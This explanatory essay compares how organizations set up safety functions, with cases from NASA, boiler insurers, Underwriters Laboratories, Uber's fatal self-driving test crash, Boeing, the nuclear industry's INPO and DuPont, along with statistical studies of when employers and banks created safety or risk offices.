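Congress worried that NASA would do too little. SpaceRef's *Space Station Incident Highlights Need For NASA Reorganization* reports that the chairman of a House committee said at a hearing that NASA's first plans fell well short. Admiral Harold Gehman, who had led the investigation, expected pressure over cost and schedule to return within 12 to 18 months. He wanted a permanent process for raising problems, so that safety would not depend on senior managers intervening at the last minute.

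NASA gave the technical authority to its chief engineer, a position it had restored since 1986. The chief engineer delegated it to senior specialists outside the program, known as technical warrant holders. After a few years, NASA gave up this single outside body. It moved most of the authority into the engineering organizations at its centers and gave separate authority to safety and medical officials. NASA kept the separate reporting lines, so those who hold the authority can appeal a program manager's decision through their own chain of command. Their funding does not come from the program.

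The NASA Engineering and Safety Center opened in November 2003 at Langley Research Center in Virginia. It addressed another of the Board's complaints, that safety staff could not do their own detailed analysis. A small permanent staff brings in specialists from NASA, companies and universities to test and study difficult problems. The center cannot stop a launch, but it can support its advice with its own evidence. It has continued to operate since the Shuttle's last flight in 2011.

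### Should safety staff be separate or embedded?

NASA's history has prompted a long dispute over whether safety staff should work in separate offices or within project teams. Supporters of separate offices argue that people whose pay and careers depend on a project will find it hard to delay it. Supporters of embedded staff reply that outsiders understand a design less well and learn about it too late to change it. AI labs face a similar choice when deciding whether to merge safety teams with research groups.

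The best evidence for separating safety offices from the programs they oversee is that NASA's safety staffing followed those programs' priorities. Marshall's safety workforce shrank in the 1980s while the number of flights rose, and the Space Station office refused Johnson's request for money. In 2003 the safety staff again depended on the Shuttle program and again had little to say. By contrast, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found the Navy's SUBSAFE program, which divides authority among three offices, "relatively immune to budget pressures". These examples show that project managers can deprive a safety office of staff and money, but they do not prove that separate funding would have saved either Shuttle.

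Separating safety groups from the programs they oversee has also not been enough on its own. Kennedy Space Center's safety office reported to the center's director in 1967 but did not get the countdown test classified as hazardous. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel was more separate from the program than any other safety group, yet it missed the problem with the booster joints and initially approved of the 1996 contract.

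Naval Reactors is the strongest example of embedded safety. Its director told the House hearing that he was also its chief safety officer and heard about problems as they happened, without layers of managers in between. By 2003 the Navy had more than 5,500 reactor-years of experience without a reactor accident. The Board also found that system safety at NASA was cut off from mainstream engineering and too weak to affect designs, as critics of separate safety offices would predict.

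Naval Reactors is hard to copy, though. Its director serves for at least eight years, so he has reason to care about problems that may take years to appear. A Shuttle manager had to keep to a launch schedule and a yearly budget.

In 1990 NASA defended project funding with three arguments:

1. Project managers might leave safety decisions to the safety office if it controlled all the money.
2. Safety staff and project staff would work together less, and managers would find it harder to fund the most important work first.
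3. Central funding would need many more administrators.

Safety managers at Goddard Space Flight Center in Maryland agreed with the policy and said it had caused them no problems. GAO answered that project managers would still be responsible for safety and would still control most of the money. Of the more than $500 million NASA spent on safety and quality, only the $124 million for the centers' own safety offices would move. GAO also doubted that such a small budget would need many new administrators. GAO's argument was stronger, because NASA mainly worried that managers would lose responsibility, and the proposal took away only their control over the people checking them.

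The two sides are partly arguing about separate questions, namely who pays safety staff and how closely those staff work with designers. The Aerospace Corporation, which checks Air Force launches, is completely separate from the programs it reviews. Its vice president for launches told the House hearing that it also works closely with the Air Force and shares its goals. NASA's record supports independent funding more strongly than it supports keeping safety staff at a distance from designers.

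Close contact between safety staff and the programs they oversee can be a risk even when the safety staff are funded independently. The Board worried that quality inspectors at Kennedy would become too "familiar" with the programs they checked. Naval Reactors addresses the opposite risk, that headquarters staff will lose touch with the reactors, by regularly sending them to work in the field.

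## What made companies create safety functions: accidents, insurers or foresight?

Most companies with well-known safety functions created them after people had died. Insurers also mattered, because they pay for accidents and can refuse to cover a machine they consider dangerous. Examples of foresight are harder to find. DuPont is a promising candidate because it wrote safety rules seven years before its deadliest gunpowder explosion, but it did not put anyone in charge of safety.

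### Steam boilers and the power to refuse cover

Americans had used steam engines for decades before anyone there founded a company to stop boilers from exploding. By the 1860s, boilers were exploding about once every four days, according to Carrier Management (2023), an insurance trade publication. In 1865, the loss of the steamboat *Sultana* on the Mississippi River killed more than 1,800 people, including Union soldiers returning from the Civil War.

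Many people called boiler explosions acts of God. According to the insurer HSB, factory owners assumed that their boilers would explode and kill a worker or two. Members of the Polytechnic Club, a group of business and civic leaders in Hartford, Connecticut, thought better materials, better designs and regular inspections would prevent explosions. In 1866 they founded HSB, then called the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, to prove it. HSB's *The History of Hartford Steam Boiler* describes insurance as secondary to preventing losses. The insurance policy gave owners a reason to accept an inspector and guaranteed the quality of the inspector's work.

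*Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*, an early actuarial paper, reports that a British company had already combined inspections with insurance in 1859.

An insurer can see the value of inspections more easily than a factory owner can. Suppose a boiler has a 1 in 200 chance of exploding each year and an explosion costs $20,000. Suppose also that inspections and repairs cost $30 a year and cut the chance to 1 in 1,000. An owner with one boiler has a 95 percent chance of getting through ten years without an explosion, so the inspections may look like a waste of money. An insurer with 2,500 such boilers would expect these yearly costs:

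| | Explosions | Claims | Inspections and repairs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without inspections | 12.5 | $250,000 | $0 | $250,000 |
| With inspections | 2.5 | $50,000 | $75,000 | $125,000 |

Hartford had 2,500 boilers under its care by April 1869. That month, one of them, in Providence, was slightly damaged. Scientific American's *Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance* quotes the company's report that an inspector went there at once and that Hartford paid for the repairs. A single good month, reported by the insurer, is weak evidence that inspections worked. A fair test would compare insured boilers with uninsured ones of similar age and use.

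An insurer that can refuse cover has an indirect form of stop authority. It sets conditions, an inspector checks them, and an owner who will not fix a fault loses the policy. The owner can still run the boiler but must pay the whole cost of an explosion. If a lender, a landlord or the law requires insurance, an owner who loses the policy may have to shut the boiler down.

Insurers can also use this power to change designs. According to HSB's *The Company*, "Hartford Standards" became the usual specifications for making and maintaining boilers. In 1919 the company began requiring a pipe arrangement, now called the Hartford Loop, that keeps a leak in the return pipe from draining the boiler.

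Insurers have limits as safety inspectors. They have a financial reason to prevent only the losses they pay for, so an insurer that covers only buildings has little reason to protect workers. They can also charge more for a dangerous machine instead of refusing to cover it, and a strict insurer may lose customers to a lax one. They have few past accidents from which to estimate the risk of a new technology.

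### Testing electrical equipment before most people had it

Fire insurers acted sooner on electricity. At the 1893 World's Fair in Chicago, which had 100,000 electric light bulbs, small fires kept breaking out in the cheap jute that covered the buildings. Worried insurers turned to William Henry Merrill, a young electrical inspector, according to the company history *Underwriters Laboratories Inc*.

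Merrill then opened a small laboratory in Chicago with $350 of equipment and signed its first test report on March 24, 1894, according to Brady's *129 Years*. The laboratory became Underwriters Laboratories, or UL. It started about 12 years after Thomas Edison opened a commercial power station in New York, when most American homes still had no electricity. UL therefore came after the first commercial use of electricity but before mass deployment.

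The fair ran without a major electrical fire, according to UL Research Institutes' *Our History*. A fire there killed 17 people in July 1893, but it started in a badly designed smokestack, according to Scientific American's *Safety science expands to meet global threats*, an article UL sponsored. The insurers' concern about wiring was therefore mostly a forecast, based on small fires and an unfamiliar technology.

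Hartford inspected individual boilers already in use. UL tested samples of a product, so a manufacturer could correct a fault before selling thousands of copies. UL could not ban a product, but an insurer could refuse to cover a building with untested equipment.

Insurers and equipment manufacturers paid for the early experiments, and UL later relied on fees from the companies whose products it tested. This resembles NASA, where projects paid for their own safety checks. A laboratory has some protection from client pressure if it has many clients and if insurers would stop trusting its mark after a careless approval.

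### Uber's test car

Uber founded its self-driving unit, the Advanced Technologies Group, in 2015. By March 2018 the unit had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division, no formal safety plan and no dedicated safety manager. The head of operations managed safety as an extra duty and had no experience in the field.

On March 18, 2018, one of the unit's test cars, a modified Volvo, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

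The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. The software labeled her first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object and as a bicyclist. With each new label it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path. Engineers had not designed the software to account for pedestrians outside crosswalks, although Uber trained its human operators to watch for them.

Uber had also removed or weakened three protections:

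- **The Volvo's own emergency braking.** Uber disabled it during automated driving because its radar might have interfered with Uber's.
- **Uber's emergency braking.** To avoid reacting to false alarms, the software waited one second after detecting an emergency. It then would not brake hard unless that could still prevent the collision.
- **The second operator.** In the fall of 2017 Uber went from two operators per car to one, which allowed it to test more cars.

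The remaining operator was streaming a television show on a phone. The NTSB named this inattention as the probable cause, but it also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision.

Each of Uber's decisions had a practical reason, but together they made the woman's life depend on one person's attention. Automation research reviewed by the NTSB shows that people are bad at watching for rare failures and get worse as the machine becomes more reliable. Uber also had direct evidence of the problem, since it caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules between April 2017 and February 2018, even though supervisors seldom looked at the video from inside the cars.

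Days before the crash, Robbie Miller, an operations manager in the unit, sent executives and lawyers an 890-word email warning of safety problems and urging the unit to work on "establishing a culture rooted in safety", according to *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager* (Corbett, 2018). A safety department might not have acted in those few days, but it would have been responsible for answering him.

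Uber stopped all road tests the day after the crash, and Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test a week later. Uber's self-driving unit then created a safety department, independent of development and testing and led by a new employee with long experience in safety management. The unit brought back the second operator, reactivated the Volvo's own automatic braking system, and installed cameras that sounded an alert when the operator looked away from the road. Any employee could now request a halt to testing but could not order one.

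When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, its cars drove a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 miles per hour. Uber's simulation suggested that its revised software would have prevented the Tempe crash by starting to brake more than four seconds before impact.

The organizational changes took longer. Uber expected to take until 2024 to finish its safety management system, a company-wide process for finding and controlling risks, but it sold the unit in January 2021.

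Uber's self-driving unit never launched a commercial driverless service, so by that measure its safety department came early. But its tests already exposed the public to danger. The NTSB argued that developers who test on public roads must expect their systems to fail and prepare for it. By that standard, Uber needed the department before its first road test.

### Boeing's new committee and its factory floor

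Boeing had safety staff long before its 737 MAX airliner entered service in May 2017, but these staff worked in separate parts of the company. When the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asked manufacturers about company-wide safety management systems in 2009, Boeing replied that it expected the benefits to be "small". In 2015 it promised to implement one as part of a legal settlement with the FAA.

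Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing everyone aboard. Shareholders sued Boeing's directors, and in 2021 a Delaware judge allowed the case to proceed. The ruling, described in *Boeing* (Weinstein, Epstein and colleagues, 2021), rested on the shareholders' allegations and company documents rather than a trial. According to these allegations and documents, no board committee was specifically responsible for airplane safety, and the audit committee concentrated on financial risk. Employees' complaints had no route to the board. After the first crash, managers took a week to notify the directors and then made attendance at the meeting voluntary.

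The judge concluded that the board had failed to make "any good faith effort" to oversee safety (Fortune, 2021). Under Delaware law, directors who make no such effort on a company's most critical risks can be personally liable. A safety committee therefore protects directors as well as passengers, so boards have a reason to create one even if they doubt it will prevent accidents.

Boeing's board approved a permanent Aerospace Safety Committee in August 2019, 27 months after the 737 MAX entered service. Edmund Giambastiani, a retired admiral and nuclear submarine officer, would chair the committee (Boeing, 2019). On September 30, Boeing announced a Product and Services Safety organization. Its head, Beth Pasztor, would report to both the committee and the chief engineer (Boeing, 2019).

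The new organization would investigate employees' safety concerns and cases of undue pressure. It would also oversee the Boeing engineers who approve designs and witness tests on the FAA's behalf. Neither announcement mentioned any power to stop production. In January 2021 Boeing put the organization under a chief aerospace safety officer, whose office Boeing (2022) describes as separate from day-to-day business.

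In 2020 Congress ordered an independent review. Its expert panel interviewed more than 250 people and in February 2024 published 27 findings and 53 recommendations in the FAA's *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report*. The panel found that Boeing's written procedures followed international standards, but many employees did not know what the safety management system was for or what their role in it was. The documents also kept changing, and the revision note in one manual read only "Major Rewrite".

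Reporting lines were still a problem lower in the company. Managers could investigate safety reports from employees whose pay they set, which made some people hesitate to report. Many doubted that Speak Up, the reporting channel Boeing had introduced in 2019, was anonymous, and preferred to tell their managers. The panel could not confirm that anyone tracked and resolved the concerns raised in those conversations. Boeing had made it harder to retaliate against the staff who act for the FAA, but managers could still influence these employees' salaries and furlough ranking.

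The panel also found that Boeing counted how many employees had finished safety training but did not test what they had learned. Product safety accounted for only about 4 percent of executives' annual bonuses for 2022.

The panel praised some of what it found, including a program in which trained employees explained the new system to their colleagues. But workers throughout the company doubted that the system would last. They had also heard that the new system should not disrupt Boeing's older safety processes, so the two ran side by side. In 2009, Boeing had similarly asked the FAA not to let new rules disturb its existing systems.

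In September 2024 the FAA accepted all 53 recommendations, 44 of them for Boeing alone, according to its *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024). Boeing's *Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report* (2024) describes a new committee where the company, the machinists' union and the FAA jointly review safety reports. The document also presents an increase in these reports as progress. That may be right, since frightened employees report less, but more reports can also mean more problems.

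Boeing created a board committee within months of the second crash, but almost five years later many of its employees still doubted they could safely report a problem.

### When every plant pays for the worst one

American power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania and about 22 years after the first full-scale American nuclear power station started up. The industry already had a federal regulator, but Bill Lee, the president of Duke Power, said the accident taught the companies that obeying regulations did not necessarily make a plant safe. NEI Insight (1999) also quotes him as saying that "we're all held hostage by the performance of the weakest among us".

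The hostage problem was partly financial, because the owners of all the large reactors share any accident costs above what the plant's own liability policy covers. Congress had created this second layer of insurance before the accident, and American Nuclear Insurers' *About us* lists it in its history as the Secondary Financial Protection program.

Suppose 70 reactors belong to such a pool and an accident at one of them causes $210 million in damage above its policy limit. Owners then owe $3 million for each reactor they have. A company that runs its only reactor perfectly would still owe $3 million for an accident at any of the other 69, so it has a reason to care how its competitors train their operators.

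The shared liability program existed before Three Mile Island without leading the companies to create INPO, so it was not enough by itself. Devanney, a commentator who is scornful of the federal regulator, argues that the accident belatedly made the companies realize they were insuring one another. They also had other reasons to act. An early account published by the National Academies shows that the accident raised doubts about how the industry selected and trained plant operators. Another accident might also have turned the public against every plant.

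INPO's main tool is the peer audit, in which experienced operators visit similar plants, watch the staff at work and criticize what they see. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *40 Years After Three Mile Island, Nuclear Plants Are Among the Safest* describes the process from the industry's side. INPO grades each plant and shares the grades with the industry's chief executives but not with the public. A chief executive whose plant gets a poor grade has to face others who may one day pay for an accident there. Visiting operators also know the work well, so they can notice bad habits that an inspector with a checklist might miss.

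INPO cannot order a reactor to shut down, but insurance gives its advice more force. Devanney says it would be nearly impossible to insure an American plant that did not belong to INPO and accept its inspections. If so, INPO has a power much like Hartford's, although it does not write the policies. Marsh's *5 lessons from the Three Mile Island nuclear accident* reports that the cover available at the time of the accident was far too small for the losses, and that a new industry insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, began providing more in 1980.

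The industry credits INPO with much of its later improvement, but some of the usual evidence is weak. In 2009 an industry witness told the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee that no commercial plant had injured a member of the public with radiation in more than 50 years, but about 20 of those years came before INPO existed. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026), Jeff Place of INPO gave the plants' own teams most of the credit for four decades of better performance. New regulations, equipment and training came in over the same period, so INPO's separate effect is hard to measure.

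Plant owners have a more lasting reason to support INPO than a single company has to support a safety office it created out of fear. Even if memories of Three Mile Island fade, every owner remains liable for accidents at other plants.

### DuPont's gunpowder rules

DuPont began as a gunpowder maker on Brandywine Creek in Delaware, and its founder, Éleuthère Irénée du Pont, planned for explosions from the start. The mills had thick granite walls on three sides. The fourth side, facing the creek, was open or made of light wood so that a blast would go out over the water. DuPont's *At our core* says that du Pont also built his own house within the blast zone to share his workers' risk.

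The company also controlled who could work with powder. In a letter of 1843, quoted in Hagley's *Powder Workers, 1820-1860*, Alfred Victor du Pont wrote that new men had to work outdoors for a considerable time before they could enter the mills. He dated this rule to 1802, when the works began. Because he was writing 41 years later, firmer evidence comes from the seven rules for the powder yard that Éleuthère du Pont wrote out by hand on January 1, 1811, described in Hagley's *DuPont Safety* (2016). They prohibited, among other things, "all kind of play or disorderly fun".

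These precautions came before the worst explosions. A blast in June 1815 killed eight workers, according to the Encyclopedia of Greater Philadelphia's *Gunpowder Industry*. The deadliest explosion in the Brandywine mills' history, on March 19, 1818, killed 34 people according to Hagley's *Company Chronology*, or 36 according to the encyclopedia. It also injured du Pont's wife, Sophie.

The encyclopedia reports that people blamed the 1818 explosion on a foreman's drinking and that the company then banned alcohol, but DuPont's history says the 1811 rules had already banned it. If the encyclopedia is right, the company made the rule in response to an accident, as in fly-fix-fly; if not, it had foreseen the danger but failed to enforce its rule on a foreman.

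In either case, DuPont had foresight without a safety function. The rules made finding hazards no one's main job, and the owners and supervisors who enforced them also had to produce powder. Like the physicists in Chicago, they had personal reasons to be careful because they were among those at risk. The founder's father died in 1817 after helping to fight a fire at the works, and the company came to require that a senior manager run any new or rebuilt mill before workers could enter it.

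The precautions at DuPont's Brandywine mills may have saved many lives, especially the walls, which didn't depend on anyone following rules. But the mills had 288 explosions between 1804 and 1921, which killed 228 people. About four in five explosions killed nobody, though we can't tell how much of that was due to the mills' design without records from similar mills. DuPont's executives began writing that "all accidents are avoidable" only in the 1920s, around the time the mills stopped making powder.

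## What do studies of many organizations show about when safety departments appear?

In the main American study of ordinary employers, most still had no safety department by 1985. Those that founded one tended to be large or to already employ lawyers or labor relations specialists. The federal workplace safety law of 1970 probably mattered too, but its effect is hard to find in the data. Histories of single companies suggest instead that accidents lead to safety functions, but historians tend to choose companies that had memorable accidents.

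### Thirty years of American employers

Dobbin and Sutton (1998), in *The Strength of a Weak State*, traced when 279 organizations created offices for personnel, benefits, equal employment, and health and safety. They sampled companies, hospitals, nonprofits and government agencies in California, New Jersey and Virginia, all with at least 50 employees. They contacted 620 organizations in 1985, received 300 completed questionnaires and dropped 21 because of poor data. Respondents supplied dates going back to 1955.

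The share of employers with a health and safety office roughly doubled between the mid-1960s and the mid-1980s, to just over 30 percent. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, which created a federal agency, OSHA, to set standards and inspect workplaces, may have contributed to the increase. But other things that encourage safety offices, such as the size of employers and the number with their own lawyers, may also have changed over the same years.

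Dobbin and Sutton separated these influences with an event-history model, which estimated how quickly employers without a safety office created one. Each employer contributed one observation per year until it created an office. At the start, 23 employers already had one. The other 256 contributed 5,388 yearly observations and created 72 offices, or about 1.3 a year for every 100 employers still without one.

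The model then estimates how each characteristic multiplies that yearly rate:

rate = e^(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

Each x is a characteristic, such as being a chemical firm (1 for yes, 0 for no), and each b is its estimated coefficient. If two employers differ only in one yes-or-no characteristic, the ratio of their rates is e^b. For chemical firms before 1970 the coefficient was 1.39, so

e^1.39 ≈ 4.0

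Chemical firms created safety offices at about four times the rate of similar employers in ordinary sectors such as printing or banking. If an ordinary employer's rate was 1 percent a year, its chance of creating an office within ten years was about 10 percent, compared with about 33 percent for a chemical firm.

The table shows the main estimates for safety offices, converted in the same way. The ranges, calculated from the published standard errors, show how uncertain each ratio is.

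| Comparison | Coefficient | Ratio of rates | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–80 against 1955–69 | 0.53 | 1.7 | 0.4 to 6.7 |
| 1981–85 against 1955–69 | 1.66 | 5.3 | 1.5 to 18 |
| Chemical firm, before 1970 | 1.39 | 4.0 | 1.2 to 13 |
| Employer with a legal office, before 1970 | 1.85 | 6.4 | 2.6 to 16 |
| Employer with a labor relations office | 1.88 | 6.6 | 3.1 to 14 |
| Ten times as many employees | 0.26 per log unit | 1.8 | 1.3 to 2.6 |

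With these other factors controlled, the rise in adoption was statistically significant only after 1980, ten years after the law.

### Did the 1970 law matter?

The estimate for the 1970s is too imprecise to rule out an effect of the law. The rate could have more than halved or risen more than sixfold. The study also counted only new offices, so it missed companies that enlarged an existing one. Dobbin and Sutton cite a 1978 study of the chemical and aerospace industries, which found that the law had led the typical firm either to create a safety department or to expand the one it had.

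The two period estimates apply to an employer in an ordinary sector with no legal office and no labor lawyer on retainer. For a chemical firm with a legal office, the coefficients add up to a higher rate before 1970 than after 1980. Those sums are very imprecise, but they suggest that the most exposed companies created safety departments first and that ordinary employers caught up later.

The evidence that laws create departments is stronger for other kinds of offices. After a run of new employment laws, organizations created personnel offices in 1970–80 at about eight times the earlier rate. The rate for labor relations offices, which no major new law encouraged, showed no general rise. Dobbin and Sutton conclude that employment law encouraged organizations to create all four kinds of offices it affected, but their evidence is weakest for safety offices.

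Their sample leaves out organizations that closed before 1985, and organizations with a personnel office were probably more likely to answer the questionnaire. Respondents also had to give founding dates for offices that their predecessors might have set up decades earlier.

### Vague laws and ambitious experts

The 1970 law did not require companies to have safety departments. Dobbin and Sutton argue that it encouraged them because it left so much unsaid:

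1. OSHA outlawed dangerous conditions without prescribing how to prevent them. It set a limit for asbestos in the air, for example, but a factory could meet it with filters, automation or a different production method.
2. The rules kept growing. By the late 1970s OSHA had standards for about 400 substances, and executives decided they needed specialists to follow the changes.
3. Safety engineers and personnel managers promoted permanent departments, which also improved their own status and careers.
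4. By the early 1980s these specialists were justifying their departments as good business. They said that safety programs won workers' loyalty, prevented bad publicity and pushed factories to replace old machinery.

The last step would explain why companies kept founding safety offices after President Reagan took office in 1981 and cut back OSHA's inspections. If they had acted only out of fear of punishment, they should have founded fewer. The rate instead stayed high, and for ordinary employers it was well above its level before the law.

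Another possible explanation is that companies needed years to find the money and staff. Dobbin and Sutton also note that executives' pay became more closely tied to share prices in the 1970s and 1980s, which made a widely reported accident more costly to them personally. The model cannot distinguish between these explanations because it uses data on when offices appeared, not why.

### Safety departments for show

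A company may create a safety department mainly to look responsible. The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in 1977 that government safety rules give organizations a reason to set up safety departments and programs as symbols of their commitment. Lauren Edelman later made a similar argument about civil rights law, that when a law is vague, a visible office serves as evidence of good faith, whatever the office does.

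Dobbin and Sutton draw on both arguments, and some of their evidence fits them. Edelman found that the average corporate affirmative action office had fewer than two employees. Personnel journals of the period recommended safety offices partly because the offices might protect a company in court. One compliance manual suggested that the safety manager accompany OSHA's inspector. The manager could then draw the inspector's attention to impressive equipment and away from small violations.

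But a safety office created for show can become useful. In the mid-1970s, safety staff in many companies said the law had raised their standing with managers. An expert hired to satisfy inspectors may still notice a dangerous machine, and managers who have praised safety in public may find it awkward to ignore a warning.

Dobbin and Sutton did not measure injuries, so their data cannot show how many of the 72 new offices made work safer. To test that, researchers would need to measure how dangerous work was before and after organizations created a safety function they were required to have.

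### When banks had to appoint risk officers

American banks provide something close to such a test. Many large companies have a chief risk officer, a senior executive who oversees whatever might cause the company serious losses. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required publicly traded banks with at least $50 billion in assets to have one, and those with at least $10 billion to have a risk committee of the board.

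Companies in trouble are more likely to appoint a risk officer, so a simple comparison of companies with and without one would be misleading. *An Empirical Investigation of the Characteristics of Firms Adopting Enterprise Risk Management* finds that companies were more likely to appoint one if they had more debt, less stable earnings and worse share performance. The same was true if their chief executives held shares and options that gained value when the share price swung more widely. Liebenberg and Hoyt (2003), in *The Determinants of Enterprise Risk Management*, matched companies that appointed risk officers with others of similar size in the same industry, and found that only heavier debt clearly set them apart. A struggling company may therefore have appointed a risk officer because it was already in danger.

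*Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) addressed this problem in two ways, using data on 94 banks from 2005 to 2015. It measured risk by how much a bank's share price moved from day to day and by its average loss on the worst 5 percent of days.

They first compared banks that had to change to comply with the law with banks that already met its requirements. If risk fell from 10 to 7 in the first group and from 9 to 6 in the second, both drops would be 3, so none of the improvement would be attributed to the new risk officers. They then compared banks on either side of the size limits, such as those with $20 billion to $50 billion in assets and those with $50 billion to $80 billion.

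Bank risk fell after the law passed, but neither method showed that risk officers or risk committees had reduced it. The first method gave weak evidence that risk officers had increased it. Because so few banks were near the limits, the study could have missed a modest benefit. It also tested only whether a bank had these functions, not how much power they held.

The effect of a risk management function may depend on how much power it has. Balasubramanyan and colleagues contrast their result with earlier work by Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli, who scored banks on the strength and independence of their risk management and found that banks with stronger functions had lower risk. Ellul and Yerramilli also described how a bank might instead hire risk managers only to please its regulators and give them no power. Another study found that banks whose risk officers reported to the board had better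 share returns in 2007 and 2008, during the financial crisis.

Appointing a risk officer might lead a bank to take more risk. *The Hazards of Expert Control* (Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, 2017) examines why banks bought more new and complex derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on other assets, after appointing risk officers. It offers two reasons. The first is that many risk officers wanted the highest profit for a given level of risk, and they saw derivatives as a way to take the bank up to its permitted limit. The second is moral licensing, in which people who have done something responsible feel freer to take risks afterward. Managers who knew that someone else was watching for danger may have watched less carefully themselves.

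Banks are an imperfect model for engineering organizations. They earn money by taking financial risks, so a good risk officer does not always try to reduce them, whereas factories do not profit from accidents. But a chemical plant can also have a safety manager with no power, and its supervisors can assume that safety is now someone else's job.

### Who shaped the early safety laws?

If laws prompt companies to create safety functions, the causes of those laws matter too. In *The Irony of Reform*, Fishback (2006) studied American workplace safety laws between 1869 and 1930, when states first sent inspectors into mines and factories.

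Before these laws, an injured worker's main remedy was to sue. The worker had to prove that the employer had been careless, and the employer could still win with any of three defenses:

- the worker had accepted the risk by taking the job;
- a fellow worker had caused the accident;
- the worker had also been careless.

In the 1910s most states replaced this system with workers' compensation. Employers now had to pay for almost every injury at work, whoever was at fault, but only up to about two thirds of the lost wages.

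This change gave employers a stronger reason to prevent accidents. Suppose a factory has 100 injuries a year, each costing a worker $300 in wages. If 20 workers win full compensation in court, the employer pays $6,000. Under workers' compensation, each of the 100 receives $200, and the employer pays $20,000. Machine guards that cost $5,000 a year and prevent half the injuries would save the employer $3,000 under the old system and $10,000 under the new one, so they are worth buying only under the new system. In practice the incentive was weaker, because employers recovered some of the cost by paying nonunion workers less.

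States with bigger factories tended to appoint factory inspectors earlier. A state without inspectors was roughly a quarter more likely to introduce them in a given year if its average factory had about five more workers. Reformers may have been more worried about large factories, or large companies may have wanted rules that would cost their smaller competitors more. Large companies supported workers' compensation, along with unions and reformers.

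In coal mining, large companies were more defensive. Mine size had no clear effect on when a state passed its first mining law, but states with more local miners' unions acted sooner. Later, states with larger mines spent less on inspection. An extra 36 workers per mine was associated with 64 cents less inspection spending per worker, in 1967 dollars, when many states spent only two or three dollars per worker. Large mines may have been cheaper to inspect, but Fishback also found evidence that companies influenced the laws and their enforcement. Pennsylvania brought 489 prosecutions under its mining laws between 1908 and 1911, 392 of them against miners.

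Historians had suggested that big mine explosions led states to pass broader safety laws. Fishback tested this and found that large accidents had a small, statistically insignificant effect on the number of safety rules and on inspection funding. His data on these outcomes came from only four years between 1902 and 1930, so he could easily have missed a burst of activity after a particular explosion.

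An explosion might have little lasting effect where mine owners have great influence over what the law requires, as they did in West Virginia. The legislature revised its mining law in 1907 after a series of explosions, but mine owners played a major part in writing it. After two more explosions, the chief inspector asked for new rules, and the legislature rejected them all.

### Learning from failed rocket launches

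Accidents may also change organizations from within. *Failing to Learn?* (Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai, 2010) examined whether organizations that launch rockets learn more from failure or from success. According to *Making the Most of Failure* in strategy+business, the study used records of more than 4,600 launches in nine countries between 1957 and 2004, including 426 failures. Organizations that had experienced failures were less likely to fail later.

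Madsen and Desai also estimated how quickly the lessons faded. After a year, organizations kept 89 percent of what they had learned from failures but only 34 percent of what they had learned from successes. If the loss continues at the same rate, the amounts left after three years are

0.89³ ≈ 0.70 and 0.34³ ≈ 0.04

so about 70 percent of the lessons of failure would remain, against 4 percent of the lessons of success. This seems to contradict NASA's history, in which reforms decayed between accidents. But even at 89 percent a year, only about 14 percent would be left after the 17 years between *Challenger* and *Columbia*.

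The statistical method may partly explain these figures. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* lists Madsen and Desai's paper among several that predict each result from an organization's running totals of past successes and failures. It tests this standard method on random data in which each attempt has a 1 percent chance of failing and nobody learns anything. The method still usually finds statistically significant learning from failure.

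The main reason is easiest to see in the launches after a company's third failure, up to and including its fourth. Across these launches, the number of past failures stays at three, while the number of successes rises with each launch until the last, which is always a failure. Successes therefore seem to make failure more likely. To fit the whole record, the method must then estimate the opposite effect for past failures, so they seem to prevent later ones.

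The paper next analyzes 111,719 American liver transplants. Under the standard method, hospitals again appear to have learned from patients' deaths, but the apparent effect is only about half the size of the one the method produces from random data. A safer method compares patients by whether the previous patient at the same hospital had died within a day. After such a death, the next patient's chance of dying that soon was about 1.8 percent, compared with 1.1 percent otherwise. The paper found no direct evidence of learning.

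This does not refute Madsen and Desai, whose model had extra controls that might have reduced the problem. A rocket failure also usually leads to a long investigation and a redesign, and a test of only the next few operations would miss slow improvements. But Madsen and Desai's precise percentages deserve little confidence. Even if organizations learn well from failure, those that closed after a failed launch could not apply what they learned.

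### The disasters that did not happen

Case histories have a related problem, because people write about the events that ended in accidents. *Columbia*'s investigators went through 30,000 documents and held more than 200 interviews, but NASA had barely investigated the foam strike on the shuttle *Atlantis* in October 2002. According to strategy+business, this was because *Atlantis* came home safely. Desai advises studying near misses and small failures instead of waiting for large ones, as reported in University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010).

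Safety functions that work well are especially easy to overlook. If a team finds a fault at the design stage, the result is a changed drawing and perhaps the minutes of a meeting. No commission investigates, because no accident happened, and the engineers may never know that they prevented one.

To see how badly this can distort the record, suppose 200 companies develop a dangerous machine. Half create a safety function before their first machine runs, which cuts each company's chance of a disaster from 20 percent to 5 percent. The other half create one only after a disaster, if they have one.

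| | Companies | Disasters | No disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early safety function | 100 | 5 | 95 |
| No early safety function | 100 | 20 | 80 |

Accidents led to 20 of the 120 safety functions, or one sixth. A historian who studies only the 25 disasters will find that 20 of those companies created their safety function afterward, and may conclude that accidents cause four fifths of all safety functions. Creating a safety function early cut the risk of disaster by three quarters, but the historian will see only the five early ones that failed to prevent a disaster, and may decide that acting early is useless.

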